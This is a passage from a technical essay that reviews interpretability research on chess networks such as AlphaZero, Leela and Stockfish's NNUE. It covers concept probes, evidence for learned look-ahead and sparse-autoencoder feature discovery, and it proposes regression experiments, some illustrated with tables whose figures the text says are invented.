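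| Probe | Accuracy alone | Accuracy minus that on the retrained network | Accuracy minus that on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Boosted trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The middle column compares the regular network with the one trained without examples of the concept. If a probe reads the concept equally well from both, training on those examples wasn't necessary to make it readable. This comparison tracked importance best, while comparison with an untrained network did not help.

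These correlations rest on only six concepts, so the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.20 to 0.97. Even for 0.92, it runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. The differences between the three kinds of probe therefore mean very little.

Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict each concept's Elo loss from its probe results, using a line fitted to the other five concepts. With probe accuracy alone, the average error was 8.8 to 9.8 points, only slightly better than the 10.2 points from ignoring the probes and guessing the average of the other five losses. With the comparison to the retrained network, the error fell to between 3.7 and 5.8 points. However, the same retrained networks also supplied the Elo losses. If hiding a concept happened to damage a network for some unrelated reason, that damage could affect both the comparison and the Elo loss.

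Elo loss is an imperfect measure of importance. The network trained without positions where only one side had a queen still valued a queen at only about half a pawn less than the regular network did. It must have learned most of the queen's value from other positions, so the loss of 31.6 points reflects the missing examples rather than a complete lack of the concept. Unlike probe accuracy, though, Elo loss does measure a consequence of removing a concept.

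### Why named concepts have an advantage

Researchers choose which concepts to probe for before the experiment begins. Suppose a network's value depends equally on 100 independent features, and people have names for 20 of them. If probes recover all 20, the study will seem to show that the network evaluates positions much as people do, even though those concepts explain only 20% of the value. The probes miss the other 80 features because nobody knew to look for them.

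To probe for a concept, researchers need labels for tens of thousands of positions as well as a name. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), an earlier paper by Hammersborg and Strümke, therefore recommends defining concepts with a program. In practice, this favours concepts that chess programmers chose to code, such as doubled pawns and open files. Players also talk about initiative or long-term compensation for a sacrificed pawn, but no standard function calculates them. Probing will usually miss these concepts too, even if the network represents them.

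A probe can also score well on a concept the network doesn't compute if that concept correlates with one it does. If material and mobility correlate at 0.8, a probe that can read only material from the activations will predict mobility with an R² of 0.64, even if the network never counts attacked squares. Pálsson and Björnsson found something similar with their retrained networks, where probes for the less important concepts did about as well on a network trained without examples of the concept as on the regular one. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe can't tell a concept from something correlated with it.

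Finally, researchers count a high score as evidence that the network represents the concept, but a low score can always be explained without concluding that the concept is absent. The low score for threats may reflect the values Stockfish assigns to them, and McGrath and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero may spread the information over too many activations for a sparse probe. Pawn concepts had disproportionately low scores, and they suggest that the penalty is harsher for these because there are more pawns on the board than other pieces. They also point out that no particular R² separates concepts that are present from those that are absent.

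All of this is reasonable, and the autoencoder experiment shows that probes do fail in these ways. But if a high score can confirm a human concept and a low score can't rule it out, published results will favour human concepts.

### How far controls help

The standard safeguard is to compare every probe's score with a baseline. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of an AlphaZero network for the board game Hex, reports selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on a concept minus its accuracy on a random control. This identifies probes that can succeed on anything. It doesn't identify probes that succeed because the concept correlates with something else the network computes, such as material in chess, since a random control has no such correlation.

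Retraining the network without the concept is a stronger control, and in chess it gave the best results. This is practical for NNUE, which Pálsson and Björnsson trained on a single consumer graphics card, but hardly practical for AlphaZero. It also requires a rule for finding the positions to leave out of training, so it only works for concepts that already have a definition.

Researchers can also find patterns in the activations first and name them afterwards. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* does this for Leela, and Monroe and colleagues do it for a network that predicts human moves. This method doesn't limit the search to a fixed list of concepts, but people still have to recognise a pattern before they can name it.

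McGrath and colleagues designed their probes to find out whether a self-taught network represents human concepts at all, and where and when those concepts appear. A bias towards named concepts does little harm for that purpose, because the question is only about named concepts. The probes scored low on the input and on the untrained network, so the results are hard to explain as an accident. The bias matters when someone uses the same results to argue that human concepts make up most of what the network has learned.

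### Early and late layers in a searchless transformer

A more recent study is less reassuring, because it found human concepts harder to detect in a network's later layers. Lomasov and colleagues probed the 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to imitate Stockfish's searched scores. They looked for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts, control of the centre and the advance of the pawns on the a-, b- and c-files. Their best method reached about 80 to 85% accuracy in layers 2 and 5, but typically only 50 to 65% by layer 15, where guessing would give 50%. They describe this as a shift from human-like to alien processing.

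The drop is too large to be sampling error. Whether it says anything about human concepts depends on what the probes were reading.

The labels come from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection for testing chess engines. According to a description on Lichess, it has 1,500 positions, 100 for each of 15 themes. Each theme groups positions by the kind of move that solves them. Swami, one of the suite's creators, explains in *STS (v3.0)* that the answers in the chapter on knight outposts share certain traits, the first being a knight move to control or occupy the centre. A position in this group therefore has a good knight move, but not necessarily a knight already on an outpost.

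Ruoss and colleagues encode the network's input as 77 symbols for the position and one more for the move to be evaluated. Lomasov and colleagues supplied the move that the model itself would choose, which in a strong model should often be the suite's answer. The two linear probes read only the activations at the move's symbol, according to their appendix.

So the probe had to recognise positions whose best move is, for example, a central knight move, using activations that started out as a code for the chosen move. This takes very little understanding of chess. Only a knight can move from f3 to e5, and a move from a4 to a5 must be an advance on the a-file. In the early layers, those activations probably still identify the move quite clearly.

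Later layers have a different task, because the network has to output a winning percentage, divided into 128 ranges, from this same last symbol. Near the end, the activations at that symbol should describe how good the move is, and the details of which piece went where can fade. Ruoss and colleagues report 16 layers and Lomasov and colleagues report 18, so layer 15 is at or close to the end. We would expect accuracy to drop there even if the network evaluated every position exactly as a grandmaster does.

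Lomasov and colleagues report no control that could separate these explanations. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 but give no results for the input, an untrained network or random labels. For AlphaZero, comparison with probes on the input and an untrained network showed that the trained network had computed something.

The third probe, a neural one, reads the activations at all 79 symbols, so it could find concepts stored with the board instead of the move. It did worse than both linear probes on every concept, usually scoring between 57 and 67% on standard chess. With suitable settings, it can ignore every symbol except the move and reproduce the logistic regression exactly, so a perfect fit to unlimited data could not be worse. The shortfall must therefore come from the penalty, the fitting procedure or the small number of examples, and it doesn't show that the information is missing.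 With 100 positions per concept and one fifth held out for testing, a probe has 80 positive examples and over a thousand weights to fit.

The 85% accuracy of the best method, called a concept vector, may also be less impressive than it looks. The method learns to rank a position with the concept above one without it, which suggests that its accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly. If so, and if the two groups have bell-shaped scores of equal spread, 85% corresponds to classifying about 77% of single positions correctly. That is close to what the logistic regression achieved for the flank pawn advances.

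The researchers also tested probes trained on standard chess on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces. They describe a 10 to 20% drop in accuracy and take it as a sign that the network memorises patterns, but the drops in their table range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The Chess960 positions were also new to the probes, not just to the network, and different experts chose and labelled them. Any of these differences could lower accuracy even if the network's understanding of a concept such as an outpost were fully general.

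The researchers could settle much of this by fitting the same probes to the code for the move before it enters the first layer. If accuracy is already about 80% there, the early layers' success comes from the move. They could also pair each board with a different legal move. A probe should then fail only if it relies on the chosen move rather than on a feature of the position.

Results from Leela are also evidence against a simple split between early layers that use human concepts and late layers that don't. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads off the moves that Leela's T82 network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. The last three layers add about 1,150 Elo points. The study then calculates how much the preferred moves at each layer change Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, and finds that in the late layers these moves shift towards protecting the player's own king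 and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference affects which moves the network plays, the researchers changed the activations at a late layer so that the opponent's threats influenced it less. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a larger gain than similar random changes produced. This is a different network, and the experiment concerns its moves rather than its value estimate. But in the layers where Leela gains most of its strength, human-written terms still describe part of what changes.

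## Look-ahead in the unexplained part

Some of the variance that concept labels leave unexplained may come from look-ahead, meaning information about future moves that a network computes in a single pass, without an external search. There is good evidence that chess networks do this. But most of that evidence comes from selected positions, or concerns the policy (the network's choice of move) rather than the value (its evaluation of the position), so it doesn't show how much of the value look-ahead accounts for. Adding the results of real searches to the labels would give a rough estimate of that share.

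### Queens that White could take

McGrath and colleagues found an early sign of look-ahead in the errors of their probe for Stockfish 8's total score. They classed the worst 0.05% of errors across 30,000 test positions, or about fifteen, as extreme. White could take Black's queen in all twelve of the extreme errors in White's favour. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because even if one position in ten offered a queen, the chance that twelve random positions all would is one in a trillion.

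The mismatch is largest halfway through an exchange of queens, when Stockfish's material count is off by a queen. The programmers had no reason to fix this, because the search plays out the exchange before evaluating the position. McGrath and colleagues point out that the evaluation doesn't have to encode what other code already supplies. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange and use the network's output directly, so the network has to allow for the recapture.

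These are the errors of a probe, so they don't show that the value uses the information about the capture, although it probably does. If it does, the same positions should also be among the worst errors of a surrogate model. But there are only fifteen of them in 30,000, so even if each error were ten times the typical one, together they would make up only about 5% of the total squared error. Hanging knights and rooks are probably more common and could account for more of it.

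Another probe predicted whether the opponent was threatening mate in one, and its accuracy rose all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead. But the mate threat is also one of their concept labels. Whether a threat one move deep counts as a concept or as look-ahead is a matter of definition, which researchers should settle before dividing the variance between the two.

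### Where Stockfish's two evaluations disagree

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson examined by hand the positions where NNUE and the handcrafted evaluation gave opposite sides a clear advantage. NNUE generally did better with threats, including some that take several moves to carry out. Typical cases were forks, mating attacks and pawns on their way to promotion.

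The inspection was qualitative, and they published examples instead of counts. They also looked only at the strongest disagreements, where tactics are most likely to appear. Forks and mating attacks clearly account for some of the half of NNUE's variance that the handcrafted terms miss, but their share could be anywhere from very little to most of it.

Pálsson and Björnsson read McGrath and colleagues as attributing AlphaZero's tactical ability to its learning a policy together with a value. NNUE has no policy, so Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a network can learn such tactics without one. However, NNUE learned from scores produced by searches, so the tactics were already in its training targets.

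NNUE is also a very shallow network, with few layers in which to work through a fork move by move. It has more likely learned to recognize positions that contain forks. Finding forks and mating attacks in the unexplained part of the evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a network looks ahead.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for future moves inside Leela's T82 network. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that T82 solved but a much smaller Leela network did not. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4.

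Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the probability of the winning move then dropped, that square had held information the network needed.

The important squares included h4, where White's rook lands on the third move (counting both players' moves). On average, patching the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the first move's square and the altered square, which obviously matter, the most influential of the other squares averaged a reduction of 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, L12H12, that carries information from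 the third move's square back to the first move's. A probe could identify the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

The main text reports how the interventions affect the policy. Those results may not hold for the value, because Leela's training fits the policy to a search's visit counts and the value to game results, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) confirms for the later BT4 network. In an appendix, however, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions, measuring the value output's win probability, and found much the same pattern. Disabling L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49, which would reduce a 50% chance of winning to 38%. On the scale from −1 to +1, the value would fall by 0.12 if the lost win probability went to draws and by 0.24 if it went to losses.

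This is the most direct evidence that look-ahead affects Leela's value, but it comes from a small selection of difficult puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to accept a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. How much such positions affect R² depends on how common they are. If the value has a standard deviation of 0.5 and look-ahead shifts it by 0.2 in 2% of positions, look-ahead accounts for about 0.3% of the variance. A hanging queen that shifts the value by 1 in the same number of positions would account for 8%.

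Two later studies measured only the policy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer puzzles and found traces of moves up to the seventh, which is the player's own fourth. The traces get weaker with distance, and the seventh move seems to be near the limit. Cruz also studied 609 positions in which Leela gave two good first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely, which is consistent with the network comparing several lines.

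*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the computation behind knight forks an average of 0.88 layers deeper. But the computation behind quiet moves and blunders also moved deeper, and it moved no further for mates in three than for mates in one. These results therefore have little bearing on look-ahead and none on the value.

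### Calculation or recognition

Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search in a forum post, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In the post, look-ahead means that the network represents future moves along one line, while search also requires it to compare several lines. The 2024 experiments show look-ahead, and Cruz's 609 positions are some evidence for search.

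A reader of the post suggested that the network may do neither and simply recognise patterns that span several moves. A knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook is ready to move to the h-file. A network that had learned this pattern might well mark h4 as the square where the rook gives mate. Patching h4 would then worsen the network's output, and a probe would find the rook's move there, even though the network had not played out any moves.

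Cruz concedes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Stockfish's terms don't include a pattern of this kind either way, so the uncertainty has limited effect on measuring how much of the value human concepts explain. It does affect what to call the missing part, since a player could describe the g6 pattern to a pupil and a programmer could turn it into a label.

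### Positions where the value misses the win

A network's output may not reflect the right moves even when the network represents them. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which T82's intermediate layers favour the correct move but the final output favours another. They found signs of look-ahead in 86% of the puzzles they could test. They attribute the failures to the late layers favouring safe play. The same change that had raised the overall solve rate, weakening the influence of the opponent's threats, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. These findings all concern the policy.

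An appendix examines the value. The table shows the average win and loss probabilities converted to the scale from −1 to +1. The third column is the average of the values after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

| Puzzles | Value of the position | Average value one move later | Chance of winning after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | −0.15 | −0.18 | 75.6% |
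| Solved | 0.48 | 0.54 | 88.6% |

In the forgotten puzzles, the player to move has a winning continuation, yet the network's value is slightly negative. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela's training uses, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of these puzzles, so an accurate forecast of the result should usually have been close to +1.

In one of the puzzles, a rook sacrifice wins the queen. Before the sacrifice, the network gives the player a 20.0% chance of winning and a 71.8% chance of losing. After the sacrifice, it gives the player a 99.5% chance of winning. The policy gives the sacrifice a probability of only 31.6%, and nearly every other move loses.

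The second and third columns of the table are close, so on average the value resembles a forecast of what would happen if the network chose the next move without searching. The match is looser for single positions. In the puzzle with the rook, the weighted average gives a 32% chance of winning instead of 20%. A label from a deep search would be near +1 in almost all of the forgotten puzzles and would predict the raw value badly. So if deep searches explain little of the value, one reason may be that the network's look-ahead is too short or too easily overridden.

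### Adding search results to the labels

No published study appears to have measured how much of a chess network's value search results explain beyond static concepts. The test is fairly simple:

1. Assign whole games to a training, validation or test set, and record Leela's raw value for each sampled position. With a searched value as the target, search labels would do well almost automatically.
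2. Fit the static labels on quiet positions only, meaning those without a check in which playing out the captures leaves the score unchanged. The error on held-out quiet positions can't come from pending captures. Compare the typical error with that on other positions, since the filter also changes the spread that R² depends on.
3. Fit the static labels again on all positions. The held-out R² is the baseline.
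4. Add the score from a capture search. The engine tries only captures, lets either side stop when capturing no longer pays, and then applies the handcrafted formula.
5. Add the scores from full searches to depths 2, 4, 8 and 16, one at a time, and record the gain in held-out R² at each step.

All the searches should use an old Stockfish that has only the handcrafted evaluation, such as version 8. A current version evaluates positions with a network that was trained on Leela's data, so a gain could come from that network's knowledge instead of the search. The scores also need to be converted to expected results, with forced mates at ±1.

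The capture search would already fix the earlier example of the hanging queen. With White to move, it takes the queen and returns a winning score. With Black to move, no capture gains anything, so the score stays about level.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Labels in the model | Held-out R² | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Static terms | 0.50 | |
| Plus capture search | 0.62 | 0.12 |
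| Plus depth 2 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Plus depth 4 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Plus depth 8 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Plus depth 16 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Here search results explain 0.23 (46%) of the 0.50 that the static terms left unexplained. About half of that 0.23 comes from captures alone, and searching beyond depth 8 adds nothing.

The 46% would still include some variation that interactions between the static labels could also explain. Suppose a flexible model reaches 0.58 with the static labels alone and 0.75 with all the search scores added. The search scores then add only 0.17, because combinations of static labels already predicted part of what the searches find. A study should report the gain over both the linear and the flexible model, since there is no way to tell from the data whether the overlap should be attributed to the searches or to the label combinations.

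### What would count for and against look-ahead

The case for look-ahead would be strongest if R² kept rising after the capture search and most of the gain came from positions where the deeper search changes the score a lot. The gain should also remain after simple tactical labels, such as forks, pins and mate threats, are added. If those labels remove most of it, the static list was just missing some well-known concepts.

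Look-ahead would be a less likely explanation if the search scores explained almost nothing more, even though the searches had changed the evaluation of many positions. Large errors in quiet positions where the deep search agrees with the static score would also suggest a different cause, either interactions between known concepts or something nobody has named.

On current evidence, the capture search would probably bring the largest gain, because pending captures are common in ordinary games and cause large errors, while the deep combinations in the Leela experiments are rare.

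Even a large gain would only show that the value correlates with search results. Both the search score and the network's value estimate who will win, so they will agree to some extent however each is computed. Suppose a knight is in a corner and the opponent can win it by force in eight half-moves. Stockfish finds this by searching. A network trained on thousands of similar positions can give this one a low value because of how it looks. Adding the depth-8 score would then raise R² even though the network had not computed any future moves.

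To get closer to an answer, researchers could take ordinary game positions, cut the link in L12H12 between the squares of the first and third moves, record the changed values and repeat the regressions. If the search scores then explained less while the static labels explained as much as before, that link would be carrying part of what the search scores explain, though it could still be carrying a remembered pattern.

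Positions where the right move looks wrong test calculation better, because familiar patterns help little there. The reader who proposed the pattern explanation started collecting such positions but put the work on hold. The forgotten puzzles are a hint of what the collection might show. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solves.

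## Concepts without names in the unexplained part

Even a flexible model given every available concept label and search score might fail to predict part of Leela's value. Some of what it misses may be chess knowledge that nobody has put into words. Researchers have found candidates for such knowledge inside AlphaZero, and four grandmasters seem to have learned from some of them. But nobody has measured how much of a network's value these candidates account for.

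### What would count as an unlabelled concept

A residual is a list of errors, which can have many causes. To trace some of them to an unlabelled concept, researchers need a feature (here, a number computed from the network's activations) that is active in positions from many unrelated games. A feature that is active in a single opening may be a memory of that opening. Adding the feature to the model also has to raise R² on games that were not used to find it.

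The feature should also not be something a fairly simple model can predict from the existing labels. If it is active whenever one side has two bishops, the researchers have rediscovered the bishop pair. Excluding every function of the labels would be too strict, because a detailed enough set of labels identifies the whole board and so determines every feature.

For a linear surrogate, one new feature raises R² by

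$$\Delta R^2 = (1 - R^2)\,\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the residual and the part of the feature that the labels don't predict. If the labels explain 75% of the variance and $\rho$ is 0.2, the feature adds 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Twenty-five such features, uncorrelated with one another, would explain everything that was left. A real concept can add much less than 0.01 if it is rare.

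### 720 factors in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues made the first attempt to find features in AlphaZero without labels. After each of the network's twenty blocks, every square of the board has 256 activations, none of them negative. The researchers approximated these 256 numbers by a weighted sum of 36 fixed patterns, or factors:

$$\hat Z \approx \Omega F, \qquad \Omega, F \ge 0$$

Each row of $\hat Z$ represents a square, $F$ holds the factors, and $\Omega$ gives the strength of each factor on each square. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, picks the factors that best reproduce the activations, here over 10,000 positions. There were 36 factors per block, or 720 in all.

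Some factors were easy to interpret. One in the third block counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to a square, which would help in working out exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves for the player, including the capture of a hanging queen. Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained.

An unexplained factor is not necessarily an unknown concept. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that later activations may no longer correspond to the squares they are drawn on, or that some factors make sense only in terms of earlier ones. The method also selects factors by how well they reproduce the activations, whether or not they affect the value. A regression on the value could have shown which unexplained factors matter, but the paper doesn't report one.

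### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to look for concepts that humans lack.

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two preferred different moves. These positions should involve knowledge that the network acquired late.
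2. In each position they ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line it preferred with lines it rated lower. They then looked for a direction in the activations, a concept vector $v$, along which the preferred line scores higher at every depth $t$:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

   Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations along the better and the worse line. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. (As printed, $v = 0$ satisfies the constraint, so the code presumably requires some margin.)

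3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in less than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students taught this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
4. They tested novelty by rebuilding each concept vector from the main directions of variation in the network's activations, once using human games and once using AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used.

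The teachability step removed 97.6% of the concept vectors, and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every thousand candidates.

The novelty test may be biased because the concept vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games. Activations from those games may reconstruct the vectors more easily than activations from human games, even when the idea is old. Applying the same procedure to a familiar concept, such as space, would show how large this effect is.

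Schut and colleagues also compared how many independent directions the activations span in AlphaZero's games and in human games. In layer 19, the last before the network splits into policy and value, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They treat the difference as an informal sign of extra concepts. In the first value layer they examined, both counts were 64, but that layer has only 64 activations, so no difference could have shown up. They then searched for new concepts mainly in layer 19 and a layer of the policy head.

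*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint) tests the method on concepts with known labels. In layer 19, the vectors ranked held-out positions correctly 99% of the time for concepts about pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's terms. Strengthening a strategic theme in the activations also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, so such vectors can influence which move it chooses. The experiment did not test their effect on its value estimate.

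### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

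| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Everyone improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the table, but the standard error looks too small. The table lists thirteen whole-number gains that add up to 11, with eight above zero and two below, and any such set has a standard error of at least 0.32. The average is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published standard error. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it is much weaker.

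It is also unclear what the players learned. The researchers acknowledge that studying the solutions may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The study compared the student networks' training with training on random positions, but it had no similar comparison for the grandmasters, such as a group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

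In an opening position that illustrates one of the concepts, a grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provokes the pawn move h6, and then retreats to e3. In one line, White soon gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

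Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the researchers say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. Some of these concepts might therefore appear in a regression as interactions between known labels. Some might also appear as look-ahead, since the concept vectors come from lines in a search.

The study provides evidence that AlphaZero has concepts that strong players don't already use, but it doesn't measure how much of the variance in AlphaZero's value these concepts explain. The researchers scored concepts by how they changed the choice of move, and nobody added the concept vectors to a regression on the value. The proportion of vectors that survived, 17 in a thousand, doesn't measure the share of variance explained, because some vectors may matter far more than others.

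The teachability filter also excludes anything a student can't learn from a small set of examples. If part of AlphaZero's judgement takes millions of games to learn, this method will miss it, however much of the value that part explains. But the 97.6% doesn't measure how common such knowledge is. The paper attributes the figure to the requirement that the student rarely agree with the final network, so the filter may have removed many vectors because weaker networks already chose the final network's moves.

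### Sparse autoencoders on chess networks

More recent work mostly uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while penalising the size of the features $f$, so that most are zero in any one position. Training requires no concept labels.

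Researchers often reintroduce labels when they judge the result. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) evaluates autoencoders on board-game models by how well they recover known properties of the board, such as where the pieces stand. This check is sensible, but a dictionary scores higher on it for finding what people have already named. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, defines a concept through a natural-language description. By that definition, a feature that nobody can describe isn't a concept yet, even if it predicts the value well.

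Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted the method to Leela's plans. The autoencoder receives the activations for a starting position and for a later position, taken from either a good line or a worse one. One group of features should capture what the two lines share, and the other should capture how they differ.

The distinguishing features barely helped to separate good lines from worse ones. A linear probe using them reached an F1 score of 0.566, compared with 0.537 for the common features. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally frequent. According to the paper's text, the common features did better, but its table shows the opposite. Poupart describes the features chosen for illustration as cherry-picked, and the two shown, piece protection and rook threats, already have familiar names.

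*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* gives better evidence that such features are meaningful. The researchers replaced the main components of Leela's BT4 network with sparse approximations called transcoders (for the layers that process each square) and Lorsas (for attention). Three chess players, who didn't know the source of each feature, then rated how consistently it responded to the same thing on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's ordinary neurons 2.05.

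*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also tests written rules for some features against board positions. For a feature that marks squares where the enemy queen threatens mate, the rule was correct in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that fit the rule. The paper attributes such gaps to feature splitting, where the network divides one human concept into several narrower ones. A feature that looks unfamiliar may therefore be part of a concept players already know.

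Another feature is in a late layer. When it is active, the network's value is above 0.8 about 90% of the time, but it is inactive on more than half of the squares in positions with values that high. Adding this feature to a regression on the value could raise R² but would explain nothing, because the feature partly encodes the value itself.

The other recent studies used networks that predict human moves. Monroe and colleagues extracted 8,192 features from Maia-3 and found many that correspond to forks and pins. They published the first 20 from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary. Some features made sense only once the researchers saw which squares activated them, so it is possible to call a feature alien too early. However, a network that imitates people is unlikely to contain concepts that people lack.

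In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether features influence the moves of Maia-2, an earlier network of this type. They used positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. Strengthening features related to the relevant concept raised its accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. They chose the features for their connection to known concepts, so the result provides little evidence about unknown ones, but a study of the value also needs a comparison with random features.

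### Adding discovered features to the regression

No published study appears to have added features discovered inside a chess network to a regression that already contains human concepts. The closest is by Press and Golubev, who fitted linear models, each using ten yes/no concepts, to Stockfish's evaluation. Sets of concepts that generalised better to new positions also matched Stockfish's choice between two continuations more often (a correlation of 0.66). But language models proposed those concepts without access to the engine's activations, and the study measured agreement rather than R².

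With Leela, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Split whole games into training, validation and test sets. Fit a flexible model with all the concept labels and search scores to Leela's raw value.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the training games, using a middle layer to avoid near-copies of the value. For each feature, record its sum and its maximum over the 64 squares.
3. Use the validation games to choose the 10, 100 or 1,000 features that improve the model most, and measure the gain in R² on the test games.
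4. Repeat the selection with equally many random features. These could be random directions in the same activations, with a threshold that makes each active as often as a discovered feature.
5. Switch off the chosen features inside Leela and check that the value changes as the regression predicts.

The random features are essential because Leela computes its value from these activations. A large enough collection of numbers taken from them will predict the value well, whatever the numbers mean. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

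| Features added | Gain from discovered features | Gain from random features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Here, ten features found by the autoencoder add as much as a hundred random ones, so it has found a more compact description than arbitrary directions give. With 1,000 features, the discovered and random sets differ little, so the total gain of 0.17 wouldn't measure unnamed concepts.

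Strong players would then look at positions where a feature is most active, with the relevant squares marked, and describe what the positions have in common. They should do this blind, with random features and features for known concepts mixed in. A second group would get only the description and predict where the feature is active in new positions. A third group would do the same prediction task with the example positions but no description.

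If the description works, a programmer can turn it into a label, and its contribution then counts as explained. If only the examples work, players can learn the concept but can't yet put it into words, much as in the grandmaster study. If neither works, the feature may still be useful to the network, but there is no evidence that a person could grasp it as a concept.

The test positions should include near misses, which are similar positions where the advantage is gone. Press and Golubev found that language models often proposed rules such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which separated the examples they were given but also held in near misses. Each feature also needs several judges. When two titled players in their study compared the same pair of explanations, they preferred the same one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

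### Many small adjustments

In the unexplained part, the network may have learned thousands of small corrections for particular arrangements of pieces rather than compact concepts. Each correction would be slightly useful but not worth naming. Stockfish's old material term contains simple corrections of this kind, since it adjusts each piece's value for the square it stands on.

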